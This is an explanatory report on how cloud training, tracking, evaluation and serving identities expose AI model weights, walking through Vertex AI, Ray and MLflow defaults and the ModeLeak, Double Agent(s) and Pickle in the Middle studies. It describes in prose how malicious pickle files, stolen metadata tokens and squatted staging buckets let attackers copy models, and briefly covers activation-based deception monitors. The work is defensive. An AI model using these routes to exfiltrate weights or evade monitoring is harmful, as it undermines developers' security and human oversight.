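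Some launchers use a separate identity from the jobs they start. For example, Weights & Biases customers set up a service account for its launcher. One way to log in to this account is with a downloaded key file, which works until it expires or someone revokes it. Anyone who finds the file can start jobs and, through them, read whatever the jobs' identities can read.

Google's permission checks can push users toward the broad default service account. In a forum thread called *PipelineJob using a dedicated service account*, a project owner tried to run a job under a dedicated account and got an error about missing act-as permission. The job ran once the owner left out the account's name, because Google then used the default. The check protects the dedicated account, but users can avoid it by using the default account, which has far more access.

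Users of Ray have taken similar shortcuts. In *Ray cluster does is not creating workers?*, a user on Google Cloud fixed a cluster by giving its worker machines the default account of Ray's autoscaler, which starts and stops machines. The user also set the widest access scope. Such threads show how identities merge, but they aren't evidence of how often it happens.

### Shared and separate identities on Kubernetes

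Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are small groups of containers, on machines called nodes. When pods share their node's identity, each pod can get the node's access token from the metadata service. If Kubernetes can place any project's job on any free node, each node's identity needs access to every project's checkpoints.

The alternative is to give each workload its own identity. An administrator creates a Kubernetes service account for the workload and links it to a cloud identity. When a program in the pod requests an access token, it receives one for the linked identity instead of the node's. Google calls this Workload Identity Federation, and AWS and Azure have equivalents.

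In the worked example, a node-wide identity would let all 150 people who act through the orchestrator reach every project. This is the case with 6,348 person-project pairs in the earlier table. Using a separate identity for each project could reduce the total to 648.

On Kubernetes, the lower figure also depends on namespaces, which are named divisions of a cluster. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can normally run them under any service account in it, so each project needs its own namespace as well as its own account. Even then, someone who breaks out of a container and takes over the node can use the identities of all the pods on it, so the most sensitive jobs need their own nodes.

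Separate identities take more work to set up. In *K8s cluster does not set serviceaccounts correctly*, a Ray user had given a cloud identity to the operator, the program that creates Ray clusters on Kubernetes. The operator could download container images, but the cluster's own pods couldn't. The reply recommended creating a new service account for the pods. It also offered a quicker option, labeled "not recommended", of reusing the operator's account. Reusing that account gives every training program on the cluster the operator's permissions.

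### ModeLeak and Google's default job identity

Google runs customers' training jobs in separate projects that it manages. The identity behind a job still has permissions in the customer's project, because the job must fetch data and save results there. In the 2024 study *ModeLeak*, Unit 42 tested how far those permissions extended on the platform then called Vertex AI.

The researchers started with the aiplatform.customJobs.create permission and needed no storage permissions of their own. They submitted a job with code that let them control the machine it ran on, and found that the machine ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. They took the agent's access token from the metadata service. The agent could create, delete, read and write all storage buckets in the customer's project. It could also list every service account and read all tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

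The machine's setup script also described repositories where Google keeps container images for internal use, and the researchers downloaded images that their original account couldn't open. They couldn't determine how much of Google's internal material this access covered. The section "What can the identity of a deployed model reach?" covers the study's other main finding, on stealing models through a malicious deployed model.

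Unit 42 reports that Google "implemented fixes to eliminate these specific issues" but does not describe the fixes. SC Media, a security news outlet, also reported them without technical details. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform contain no entry on the study.

Even after the fixes, the service agent's role lets it create, list and delete storage buckets and read, write and delete files across the project, according to Google Cloud. The role also lets it create access tokens for other service accounts. Google may have closed the access to its internal repositories, but neither Unit 42's account nor the bulletins confirm this.

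The role also contains aiplatform.customJobs.create, so a training job running under the default identity can start more training jobs. Google has in effect given every such job an orchestrator's main permission and access to all the project's weights.

### Replacing the default

Training jobs still ran as the service agent by default in 2026. When many people start jobs in one project but each person's jobs should reach only certain buckets, Google Cloud suggests specifying a different service account for each job.

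Google allows at most 20 of these custom accounts per project, region and service. The company in the worked example has 40 model projects, so it would need at least two Google projects or regions to give each one its own account.

Anyone who can create jobs can also bypass the custom accounts by leaving the account field empty, which gives the job the broad default. A company can reduce this risk by storing checkpoints in a different Google project from the jobs. The service agent can't read buckets in another project until someone grants it access there, and the company can grant access to its narrow custom accounts instead.

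### XM Cyber's finding about viewers

Permission to start a training job is substantial, and an administrator might hesitate to grant it. But in *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber found a way to reach the same service agent from Google's read-only Viewer role for Vertex AI.

Their finding concerns Google's managed version of Ray, in which each cluster has a head node that coordinates the work and worker nodes that carry it out. Google attached the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node by default. Anyone with the permissions aiplatform.persistentResources.get and aiplatform.persistentResources.list could open the cluster's page in Google's web console and follow a link to a command line on the head node. The command line gave full control of the machine, including access to the service agent's token.

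Shparaga and Hasson found that they could use the token to read and write in storage buckets, but not to create tokens for other service accounts. The service agent's role includes that permission, but the token's access scope didn't cover those requests. Their findings, published in January 2026, also support the conclusion that Google's fixes after *ModeLeak* left the agent's storage access in place.

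The head node has little need for that access because it only coordinates training. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the company prevents Ray from scheduling work on the head node. The head node still gets the same broad identity as the machines that run the training.

*Double Agent* describes a second route through Agent Engine, Google's service for running AI agents. A person with the aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update permission could replace an existing agent's code with new code that ran under its service agent, which could read the project's buckets. The person needed no storage permission in the project because Agent Engine accepted the new code from a public bucket in any account.

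| Starting permissions | Identity obtained | Access to the project's buckets |
|---|---|---|
| aiplatform.customJobs.create | Custom Code Service Agent | Read and write |
| aiplatform.persistentResources.get and .list, with a Ray cluster running | Custom Code Service Agent | Read and write |
| aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update, with an agent already deployed | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Read |

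### Was the access intended?

Google told the researchers that its services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. This account comes from Shparaga and Hasson, whose employer sells software for finding attack paths. It is consistent with the absence of a security bulletin on the finding.

The reply is reasonable about the command line itself. Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell* presents a similar feature for training jobs as a debugging aid and lists checking the container's permissions among its uses. When Google Cloud introduced that feature, it told users they could run commands with the same credentials as their training code. A researcher who already writes the training code gains little access this way.

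A viewer gains a great deal, and here the reply is much weaker. Google asks for more rights before people can do comparable things elsewhere on the platform:

- According to Google Cloud's *Create a persistent resource*, a person needs the Administrator role, or another role with the same permission, to create the kind of long-running cluster that Ray uses.
- A person who wants to open a command line in a colleague's training job may need extra permissions, which Google suggests getting through the platform's User role. If the job has a custom service account, the person also needs act-as permission on it.
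- To connect to a Ray cluster through its public address, a person needs at least the User role.

The last rule applies to Ray's client software and doesn't mention the web console, so it doesn't strictly contradict what the researchers found. But it is hard to see why Google would deliberately give viewers full control of a cluster's head node while refusing them an ordinary connection to the cluster, so an oversight in the Viewer role seems more likely.

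Google has a better case on Agent Engine, because someone who is allowed to replace an agent's code can expect to run code under the agent's identity, much as with a training job. The remaining problem is how much that identity can read by default, which Unit 42 also criticized in a later study of the same product.

Whether Google intended the access makes no practical difference to a company with checkpoints to protect. While a Ray cluster with the default identity is running, everyone with the Viewer role can effectively read the project's buckets. Administrators often give read-only roles to people such as auditors and managers, and a count of people who can start jobs would miss them.

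Shparaga and Hasson recommend withholding the persistentResources permissions from people who don't need computing access. A company can also name a custom service account when it creates a cluster, so that anyone who reaches the head node gets only that account's permissions. Google doesn't automatically upgrade running clusters, so teams may have to recreate existing ones to get any future fix. Google recommends replacing clusters at least every 30 days.

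### Ray's own role on AWS

Ray, an open-source project, has a similar default for companies that run it themselves on AWS. Aqua Security found that Ray automatically creates a role called ray-autoscaler-v1 and attaches the AmazonS3FullAccess policy to it. Anyone who takes over a machine with this role can read every checkpoint in the account and change files that other services depend on, as in Aqua's SageMaker test.

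Aqua tried to contact Ray's security team and had received no response when it published its findings in 2025.

Ray's documented default stayed the same after Aqua's report. In copies of its documentation from May 2024, before the report, and January 2026, Ray gives nodes full permissions for storage and EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service. Both copies describe this as "a good default for trying out Ray clusters" and add that users may want to reduce the permissions for security reasons. Documentation can lag behind code, so a company would need to check the role in its own account to confirm which permissions it has.

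Ray's head node needs EC2 permissions to start and stop other machines. Workers may need to write checkpoints to a bucket, which Ray's documentation mentions as an option in its tool for tuning models. By default, the head node and the workers all get full access to EC2 and S3, so a training program on a worker can also start or delete machines across the account.

Ray can optionally send measurements to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. To do this, it creates another role, which users are instructed to assign to all worker nodes. This role includes iam:PassRole and permission to send commands to other machines. Depending on the scope of these permissions, a training program could use them to act through identities with more access than its own.

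Ray lets users specify a different role for each type of node. If no training code runs on the head node, a company could give that node permission to manage machines and give the workers access to one project's checkpoint folder. Anyone who controlled the head node could still send work to the workers, but would reach only that project's checkpoints instead of the whole account's.

Toil, a program for scientific workflows, combines even more permissions than Ray. Its *Minimum AWS IAM permissions* lists full control of machines and storage together with iam:PassRole, all without limits on which resources they cover. Toil adds these permissions by default when it launches a cluster. By contrast, SkyPilot, which launches jobs on several clouds, listed full storage access as optional in its 2024 AWS setup guide. This suggests that a launcher can start jobs without access to every bucket, and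 that users who need storage can add it separately.

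## Do experiment trackers and evaluation harnesses need to read the weights?

An experiment tracker needs only the measurements from a training run and, if the team wants to find the saved model later, the address of the checkpoint. It doesn't need to read the weights. For most evaluations, a harness doesn't either, because it can send its test questions to a model that a separate program runs. In the worked example above, 200 people can act through the tracker and 60 through the harness. Removing these two identities' storage permissions would close 260 of the 561 routes, though many of these people would still have another route.

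### How a download works in each kind of tracker

MLflow is an open-source tracker that a team can run on its own server. It uses the term "artifacts" for the files that belong to a training run, and MLflow's *Artifact Stores* gives model weights as an example. When a team connects the server to a bucket, files pass through the server by default, and only the server needs credentials for the bucket. A researcher who downloads a colleague's checkpoint this way doesn't need them.

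1. The researcher's program asks the tracking server for the file, and sends a username and password if the team has turned on logins.
2. The server looks up in its own database whether the researcher may read that experiment.
3. The server requests the file from the bucket under its own service identity.
4. The storage service checks the policy for the server's identity and returns the file, which the server passes on.

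The cloud's permission system checks only the server's access, not the researcher's. MLflow warns that the proxy in effect gives users access to every artifact the server can reach. When a request comes from a role, AWS records that role as the requester in the storage log, so downloads by all 200 users would appear under the tracker's role. Only the tracker's own records could show who received the file.

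In the other design, the tracker stores a reference to the checkpoint instead of the file. Weights & Biases (W&B), the commercial tracker that Solar Open's engineers used, offers this as an option. According to W&B's *Track external files*, a reference contains only information about the files, such as their size and a checksum (a short code that changes if the contents change). If the bucket keeps old versions of its files, the reference also includes the version. Downloading a checkpoint through a reference takes different steps from downloading one that the tracker stores.

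1. The researcher's program asks the tracker for the reference, and the tracker checks the researcher's account.
2. The program looks for cloud credentials on the researcher's machine and uses them to request the file from the bucket.
3. The storage service checks the permissions behind those credentials and sends the file.

When the tracker stores only a reference to the checkpoint, the researcher needs permission from both the tracker and the storage system. Someone with only a tracker account can learn where the checkpoint is but can't open it. The storage log records the identity behind the researcher's credentials, which in a notebook with a shared role is just the shared role. References therefore improve the log only if people also have separate identities.

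Teams have to choose references deliberately, because Weights & Biases' software uploads the files themselves to the tracker's servers by default, which can give another company a copy of the checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* has sample code that uploads small configuration files and records the checkpoint folder only as a reference. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation* describes a similar function in another tracker, for data that is too large to copy.

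### Downloads through signed links

The MLflow server can also create a signed link that lets the user's browser or program download the file straight from the bucket. This avoids the timeouts that can occur when large files pass through the server. Anyone who has the link can download the file until the link expires, which is after 300 seconds by default.

AWS's *Using presigned URLs to identify per-requester usage of Amazon S3* explains that a presigned link gives its holder the access of the identity that signed it. If the tracking server signed the link, the log entry therefore still points to the server. AWS's *Identifying presigned requests* describes a log field that identifies requests made with a presigned link. A company can also write code that adds the researcher's name to each link so that the name appears in the log.

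Signed links can undermine a team's decision to control access through the cloud's policy. MLflow has a setting under which users read and write the bucket with their own credentials, but since version 3.15.0 the web interface requests a signed link from the server in this mode too. If the server's identity can read the bucket, a user with no storage permission could download a checkpoint in the browser. A team that relies on the cloud's policy should therefore not give the tracking server read permission.

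| Design | Identity that needs read access to the bucket | Permission system that decides on the researcher's download | Identity in the storage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxied | Tracking server | The tracker's | Tracking server |
| Signed link | Tracking server | The tracker's, when it creates the link | Tracking server, with a sign that the request used a link |
| Referenced | The researcher's own, or their notebook's | The cloud's; the tracker's covers only the reference | The researcher's own, or their notebook's |

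On AWS, a company has to turn on detailed logging of file reads and pay for it. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* says that the logs show the user, role and session behind each read, usually within five minutes, and cost $0.10 per 100,000 events. At 100 megabytes per request, loading one of Solar Open's 1.3-terabyte checkpoints takes 13,000 requests, which cost about 1.3 cents to log, so cost is a poor reason to leave checkpoint buckets without these logs.

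### Which design protects the weights better?

The proxy has two advantages. Its users hold no storage credentials, so they can't read files outside the tracker, and an administrator can cut off a person's access in one place. MLflow's documentation says that direct access to the bucket may not be good security practice. That is right if the alternative is to give all 200 tracker users read access to the whole bucket.

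References work better than a proxy once a company has limited each person's cloud permissions to their own projects, because a thief who takes over the tracker gets a list of addresses rather than every checkpoint that the proxy's identity can read. A company that prefers a proxy can reduce the potential loss by running a separate server, with its own identity, for each project or group of projects.

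MLflow records the storage location when someone creates an experiment, so existing experiments keep that location after an administrator turns the proxy on. A company may therefore use both designs for years and need to secure both.

### Who can read models by default

By default, an MLflow server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. It also doesn't require a login unless an administrator starts it with an extra option, as MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* explains. If a team opens the server to colleagues without this option or another login system in front of it, anyone who can connect can download the models.

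Even with logins turned on, users can read all experiments and models unless an administrator changes the default permission, according to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*. MLflow can divide a server into isolated workspaces, but this feature is also off by default. If the company in the worked example has already split its other identities, giving each project its own workspace could reduce the number of person-project pairs from 8,248 to 648. The server's identity could still read all 40 projects, so the lower figure would depend on the server checking every request correctly.

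Before MLflow 3.17, access to an experiment gave access to everything in it, including its models. Administrators can now let an auditor see an experiment's charts and block access to the models with an explicit rule. The rule applies to all models in a workspace and can't be limited to particular ones, and it has no effect on workspace administrators. It covers only what MLflow calls logged models, so a team that saves checkpoints as ordinary files should test whether the rule blocks them.

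When a team first turns on logins, MLflow creates an administrator account with a password published in its documentation. MLflow recommends changing this password as soon as possible. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, classifies the built-in password itself as a vulnerability and rates its severity 7.3 out of 10. If the password hasn't been changed, anyone who can reach the login page can log in as an administrator and read every project's models.

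### Missing permission checks in 2026

With a proxy, one missing check in the tracker can expose checkpoints that the cloud's policy would have protected. *CVE-2026-33865* (2026), a bulletin from Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes such a flaw, which has its own number, CVE-2026-33866. MLflow did not check permissions at one of the addresses from which users download saved models, so a user with no permission for an experiment could download its models. The flaw affects versions through 3.10.1, and Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package* (2026) advises upgrading to 3.11.0rc1 or later.

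The tracking server was a confused deputy. The flaw would not have exposed the checkpoints if the server's identity had lacked read access to them.

Snyk lists a 0.01 percent chance of exploitation, which places the flaw among the least likely to be attacked. That score estimates attacks across the internet over the following month, so it is a poor guide to the risk from an employee who already has a tracker account and wants another project's model.

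A second flaw let one user overwrite another's model because MLflow, in proxied mode, didn't check permissions when users uploaded large files in parts. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) rates it critical, at 9.0 out of 10. If an evaluation harness loaded a replaced model with hidden code, a person with access to one project's tracker could reach every checkpoint the harness can read, as with the malicious checkpoint described earlier.

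The database entry describes the flaw as fixed in version 3.10.0 but lists versions through 3.10.1 as affected. An administrator can avoid this uncertainty by upgrading to 3.11.0 or later, which the fix for the download flaw requires anyway.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package* describes a similar omission in the step that registers a new model version. MLflow checked that the file belonged to the training run the user named, but not that the user was allowed to read that run. These flaws are a good reason not to make a tracker's permission checks the only barrier around valuable weights. They don't show that MLflow is less secure than commercial trackers, whose code is harder for outsiders to inspect.

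### A harness that loads the checkpoint or queries a served model

Many harnesses load the checkpoint themselves, under their own service identity. The machine that holds the weights may also run scoring scripts, test files from outside the company, and programs the model wrote in a coding test. Anyone who can change one of these may be able to copy the weights. The identity also needs read access to every checkpoint that someone might want to test, so a company that splits identities by project may be tempted to exempt the harness.

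Alternatively, a separate program called an inference server can load the checkpoint and answer requests over the network. The harness sends it questions and scores the answers, so the harness's identity needs permission to send requests and save results, but not to read the bucket. Someone who takes over the harness can send requests to the model, and possibly to models from other projects, but can't download the model's files. The storage log shows the inference server reading the checkpoint when it starts, and the server can log who sent each question.

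In the worked example, this change would let the evaluation team compare all 40 projects without the exception that raised the total from 648 to 2,928 person-project pairs, so the total could return to 648. However, the inference server's identity would need read access to all 40 projects' checkpoints. If the 60 people who use the harness can also change the server's code or start jobs under its identity, the total is 2,928 again, so the company gains only if a smaller group controls the server.

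Using a separate server also takes more work, because someone has to start one for each checkpoint under test. The ByteDance figure given earlier, 19,844 checkpoints rearranged for evaluation in six months, comes to about 109 a day. At that rate, an orchestrator has to start and stop the servers automatically. As with training jobs, it can do this without reading the weights.

The team also has to make sure it is testing the same model. Inference servers often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory and time, which can change scores slightly. Running the server at the checkpoint's original precision avoids this but makes the tests slower.

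### What each type of evaluation needs

| Type of evaluation | What the evaluator needs | Can the evaluator work without reading the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers, coding tasks, tests of refusals, tasks with tools | Text outputs | Yes, through an ordinary inference server |
| Multiple-choice tests scored by probability, prediction error on held-out text | Token probabilities | Yes, if the server returns probabilities for text that the harness supplies |
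| Detectors that look for signs of deception or other behavior inside the model | Internal activations | Yes, if the server exports activations or runs the detector itself |
| Experiments that change the model's internal state while it runs | Internal activations, and a way to alter them | Yes, but the server needs special functions for this |
| Searches for harmful prompts that use gradients | Gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output | Yes, if a separate service calculates them |
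| Tests of whether further training adds dangerous abilities or removes safeguards | The weights, in a program that can train them | Only if a separate service does the training |
| Tests of a new file format or compression method | The weights themselves | Usually not, because the test works on the files |

Token probabilities explain why some teams load checkpoints even for simple tests. (Tokens here are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and have nothing to do with access tokens.) In many multiple-choice tests, the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the harness calculates how probable each option is according to the model. For a question q and an option made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the score is:

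log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The harness chooses the option with the highest score, sometimes after adjusting for length. To compute the scores, it needs the model's probability for each token in each option. Many commercial interfaces return probabilities only for text that the model generates, so they can't support this test. A company that runs its own inference server can make it return probabilities for supplied text too, which gives the harness much less access than letting it read the checkpoint.

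Exporting a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates as it processes text, can involve as much data as copying its weights. Suppose that a model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per token. At two bytes per number, the weights take up 140 gigabytes and the activations take up 1.3 megabytes per token. Exporting the activations for 107,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore transfers as much data as copying the whole model, so an alarm based on volume could not distinguish this experiment from a theft.

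Running the analysis beside the model and returning only the results solves this problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes similar monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all evaluations with tools on its more capable models, so activation access can be a routine part of running a model.

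Tests that involve further training are the hardest to run without giving the evaluator access to the weights, because a program has to load the checkpoint, change it and save the result. But the evaluator doesn't have to control that program. A training service could accept the evaluator's data and settings, keep the new checkpoint in its own storage, and let the evaluator query the new model. The new checkpoint needs at least as much protection as the original, particularly if the test has removed the model's safeguards. The section "Can a workload use weights without being able to copy them?" covers stronger designs, in which even the machine that uses the weights can't release them.

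### Shared credentials and leftover copies

Evaluation systems also depend on supporting services, and when many workloads share a credential, one failure can affect them all. Before its July 2026 security incident, OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for a supporting service, so when that service was compromised, all of them were affected. If each workload has its own credential, a company can revoke one without interrupting the other workloads and can see which workload used a given credential.

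After the incident, OpenAI moved the affected family of checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations, and began changing the keys. It also reduced standing access in its research systems, which had downsides covered under "What breaks in research when access is narrowed?".

OpenAI had reported the family's weights locked down by July 23, but it found another, little-used checkpoint and shut it down on July 29. A harness that loads its own checkpoints makes it harder to find every copy, because each machine it uses may keep one on its disk after the test ends. If the harness queries an inference server instead, the company has to search only the server's machines and the original storage.

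## What can the identity of a deployed model reach?

A machine that serves one model needs to read only that model's files. On Google's Vertex AI, the identity behind a deployed model could read more. Researchers used it in 2024, and again in 2026, to copy other models deployed from the same test project. The default identity of a deployed AI agent could read every bucket in the customer's project.

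### The path from upload to serving

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) describes how a model gets from a developer's machine to the servers that answer users' requests.

1. A developer or a deployment pipeline uploads the finished model with Google's Python library. The library copies the files to a staging bucket, which holds them temporarily.
2. The library adds the model to the Model Registry, a catalog of the customer's models and their versions. The entry refers to the staged files.
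3. A service agent, the AI Platform Service Agent, reads the files from the staging bucket.
4. Someone deploys the model to an endpoint, the address that receives requests. Google then starts a serving container, a packaged program that loads and runs the model. The container runs in a tenant project, which Google owns and uses to host its service for the customer.
5. The container loads the model under its own service identity, an account named custom-online-prediction.

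Three identities need access: the uploader's identity must write to the staging bucket, the service agent must read from it, and the serving account must read one model.

By the last step, a second copy of the weights is in a bucket that Google owns. The customer may have restricted the original checkpoint to two people, but that policy doesn't apply to the copy. A search of the customer's own policies would also miss the serving account, because its permission to read the copy belongs to the tenant project.

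According to Google Cloud, the serving account can read the model files that the platform makes available to the container, and developers shouldn't rely on it for anything else. This doesn't rule out other access. Customers can't change the account's permissions. Restricting the platform's service agents doesn't affect the account, so an administrator who restricts them may wrongly assume that deployed models are restricted too.

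### How a model file can take over the identity that reads it

An outsider usually needs to run code under a deployed model's identity to use its read permissions, and some model formats make that possible. Python programmers often save models with pickle, a standard Python module, or with joblib, which builds on it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can call functions unrelated to the model. Python runs the instructions while it loads the file, before the serving program can check whether the result is a model. Someone who gets a malicious pickle file loaded can therefore run code as the serving container, obtain its access token from the metadata service, and read everything its identity can read. The code runs again whenever a new copy of the container starts, so the person keeps this access for as long as the model stays deployed.

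A weight format that stores only numbers closes this route. But a model on Vertex AI also comes with a container image, the packaged software that runs it, and a malicious image can run code regardless of how the weights are stored.

### *ModeLeak*: a deployed model that copied others (2024)

*ModeLeak* also tested what a malicious model could do once a company had deployed it. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a model in a public repository, and a data scientist at the target company imports and deploys it. The attacker needs no account at the company. Unit 42 simulated this in its own test project by exporting a harmless model, changing its container image, and importing it again.

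The model's code ran under the custom-online-prediction account. This account was read-only, and the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete things with it failed. But it could list all three Kubernetes clusters in the tenant project and download the container images of every model deployed from the test project, including images that represented other teams' work.

The account could also copy the tenant project's buckets, which held the files of all the deployed models. Unit 42 confirmed whose files they were by matching ID numbers in the bucket paths to entries in the project's model registry.

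Some of the files were adapters, which are sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's console disabled the export button for these fine-tuned models, so customers couldn't use it to download their own adapters. But a malicious model deployed in the same project could copy them.

An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so a thief who has only the adapter doesn't have a complete model. The loss could still be serious for a company that fine-tuned on private data, since a thief who also has the base model could combine the two. The other models that Unit 42 copied were complete.

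Unit 42 reports that the fixes mentioned earlier also covered this finding. It advises companies to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, and to check every model before deployment, including those from internal teams. It also recommends separating test environments from production so that unchecked models don't run beside valuable ones.

In the worked example, splitting the company's own identities by project restricts access less if the company deploys all 40 projects' models from one Google project. If the serving account can read all 40 deployments, the 25 people who can deploy models can reach every project, as they could before the company split its deployment pipeline. There are then 1,598 person-project pairs instead of 648.

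If the pipeline accepted pickle files from everyone, all 204 people who aren't administrators could act through the serving account, and the total would rise further, back to 8,400. These figures cover deployed models rather than every checkpoint, but a thief would often want the deployed version most.

### *Double Agents*: the default identity of an AI agent (March 2026)

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as looking up records in a database. An agent can send requests to a model that runs elsewhere, so it does not need to read the model's weights.

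In Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026), researchers used their permission to deploy an agent with a malicious tool on Google's Agent Engine in a test environment. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool obtained the access token of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the default identity for all agents in the project. An attacker without permission to deploy an agent could instead publish one that looks useful and wait for a company to deploy it.

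With this token, the researchers could list and read every bucket in the customer's own project, whereas the serving account in *ModeLeak* had given access to Google's copies of deployed models. If a company kept checkpoints in the same project, including unfinished ones that nobody had deployed, every agent with the default identity could read them.

The similarly titled *Double Agent*, by Shparaga and Hasson, described this account two months earlier and lists the same four storage permissions. Because two security companies agree on what the account could read, the finding is more reliable than if only one had reported it.

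The token also gave access to some of Google's own material. Unit 42 downloaded restricted container images that form the core of Agent Engine, and found files from the agent's deployment in the tenant project. One of these files held the agent's code in pickle format. Unit 42 didn't test whether an attacker could replace it, but warned that anyone who did might gain lasting control of the agent. Google confirmed that the service agent can't alter the production images, so an attacker couldn't have infected other customers' agents that way.

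The access scope on the agent's machine was also very broad. It covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit it. The service agent had no permissions in those services by default, so the scope alone didn't expose anyone's email. But if an administrator had later granted such permissions, the scope would not have stopped the agent from using them.

In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses and recommended that customers supply their own service account ("Bring Your Own Service Account"). Google has also changed how its development kit deploys agents, and the researchers' original code may no longer work. But Unit 42 doesn't report that Google removed the default account's permission to read buckets. That is consistent with Google's earlier reply to Shparaga and Hasson that its services were working as intended.

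According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, the shared service agent was still the default in June 2026, and it remained the default in August. Administrators can give the service agent extra roles when a deployed agent needs them. But Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* explains that an agent can reach everything its service account can. A role added for one agent therefore extends to every other agent that uses the default.

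Google now recommends giving each agent its own identity. The standard roles for that identity let the agent write logs, call models, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. If an ordinary agent can work with only these permissions, the older default identity probably did not need read access to every bucket.

### *Pickle in the Middle*: an outsider's model file (June 2026)

The attacker in *Pickle in the Middle* needs only an ordinary Google Cloud project and the target's project ID, which is often public. The attacker has no account or permissions at the target company and doesn't have to persuade anyone to import a model.

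The flaw was in the first step of the deployment path. If a developer didn't name a staging bucket, Google's library built a name from the project ID and region, then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an outsider could create the expected bucket first. The developer's library would then upload the model to the outsider's project.

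The outsider got a copy of that model from the upload alone, without using any service identity. To reach other models, the outsider had to replace the uploaded file with a malicious pickle file before the service agent read it. In Unit 42's test, an automated program replaced the file 1.4 seconds after the upload, and the service agent read it at about 2.5 seconds. When the researchers, acting as the victim, deployed the model, the malicious file ran in the serving container and sent them the access token of custom-online-prediction.

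The token let the researchers read files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. They could also read the tenant project's logs, which contained the names of its clusters and other active deployments. In the customer's own project, they could list the names of all BigQuery datasets and tables and see who had access to the datasets. An attacker could use the access list to choose which account to target next.

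Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google assigned it top priority four days later. Version 1.144.0 of the library, released on March 31, adds random characters to the bucket's name so that outsiders can't predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, also checks that the bucket belongs to the customer.

These fixes protect only people who install them, because the flawed code was in a library that runs on customers' machines. The Hacker News, a security news site, advises companies to check the version in notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines as well as in production. A researcher who uploads a model from a notebook with the old version could still send it to an outsider's bucket. Specifying a company-owned staging bucket avoids the problem, and Unit 42 recommends this even with the new version.

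The attack failed if the customer's default staging bucket already existed in that region, so a new project was more exposed than an old one. The test used a 601-byte model file, and the timing could be quite different for a model of several hundred gigabytes. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of real attackers using the flaw.

Google had recently fixed a similar mistake in Vertex AI Experiments, the platform's experiment tracker. According to a Google Cloud bulletin published on February 20, 2026, the tracker used predictable bucket names, so an outsider could also steal models and run code in another customer's environment (CVE-2026-2473). The fix came in version 1.133.0, but Unit 42 found the upload function vulnerable in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0.

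As of late October 2026, Google's bulletins for the platform had no entry for the upload flaw, so a company that upgrades only in response to a bulletin could still be running a vulnerable version.

### What the fixes closed and what they left

| Study | Starting position | Identity obtained | Weights it could read | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ModeLeak*, 2024 | A malicious model that someone in the project deploys | custom-online-prediction | All models deployed from the project, including adapters | Fixes that neither side has described |
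| *Double Agents*, March 2026 | A malicious agent that someone in the project deploys | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Any checkpoint in the customer project's buckets | New documentation; advice to supply a custom account |
| *Pickle in the Middle*, June 2026 | No access; a project of the attacker's own and the target's project ID | custom-online-prediction | The uploaded model, and models from other deployments in the tenant project | Random bucket names and an ownership check in the library |

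The serving account could read other deployments' weights in 2024, and still could in early 2026, after Google's fixes for *ModeLeak*. Google may have fixed other problems found in 2024. In 2026, the researchers saw the addresses of container images in the logs, but they don't report downloading the images or copying any adapters. They may have been unable to or may not have tried.

The two library fixes of 2026 stop an outsider from intercepting an upload, but they don't change what the serving account can read. If a data scientist deployed a malicious model from a public repository today, as in the *ModeLeak* scenario, its code might still be able to copy the project's other deployed models. Google may have narrowed the account's permissions without announcing it, but a company shouldn't assume it has.

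All three studies took place in the researchers' own test environments, and none shows the theft of a frontier model. The models that Unit 42 copied through the serving account came from its own deployments, so the tests don't show that one customer's serving account could read another customer's models. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that look for such problems. But Google gave the upload flaw its top severity rating and changed its library twice, which is good evidence that the flaw was serious.

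The results are specific to Google's platform. A developer that serves models on its own clusters won't have these accounts, but it should still test whether the identity that loads one model can also load the others.

### Supplying a custom service account

A customer can name its own service account when it deploys a model, which Google Cloud says overrides the default access for that model. The container can then use any permissions the account has, so this improves security only if the customer keeps those permissions narrow. An account that can read the customer's checkpoint bucket would give a malicious model more access than the default account did in Unit 42's tests.

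The replacement has other limits:

- Google requires the customer to give the AI Platform Service Agent the Service Account Admin role on the custom account. This role includes the right to decide who may act as the account, so anyone who gains control of the service agent could also gain control of the custom account.
- When a customer runs a model on a stored batch of data instead of live requests, the platform still reads and writes storage through the service agent.
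- Google still uses its default account to fetch container images.

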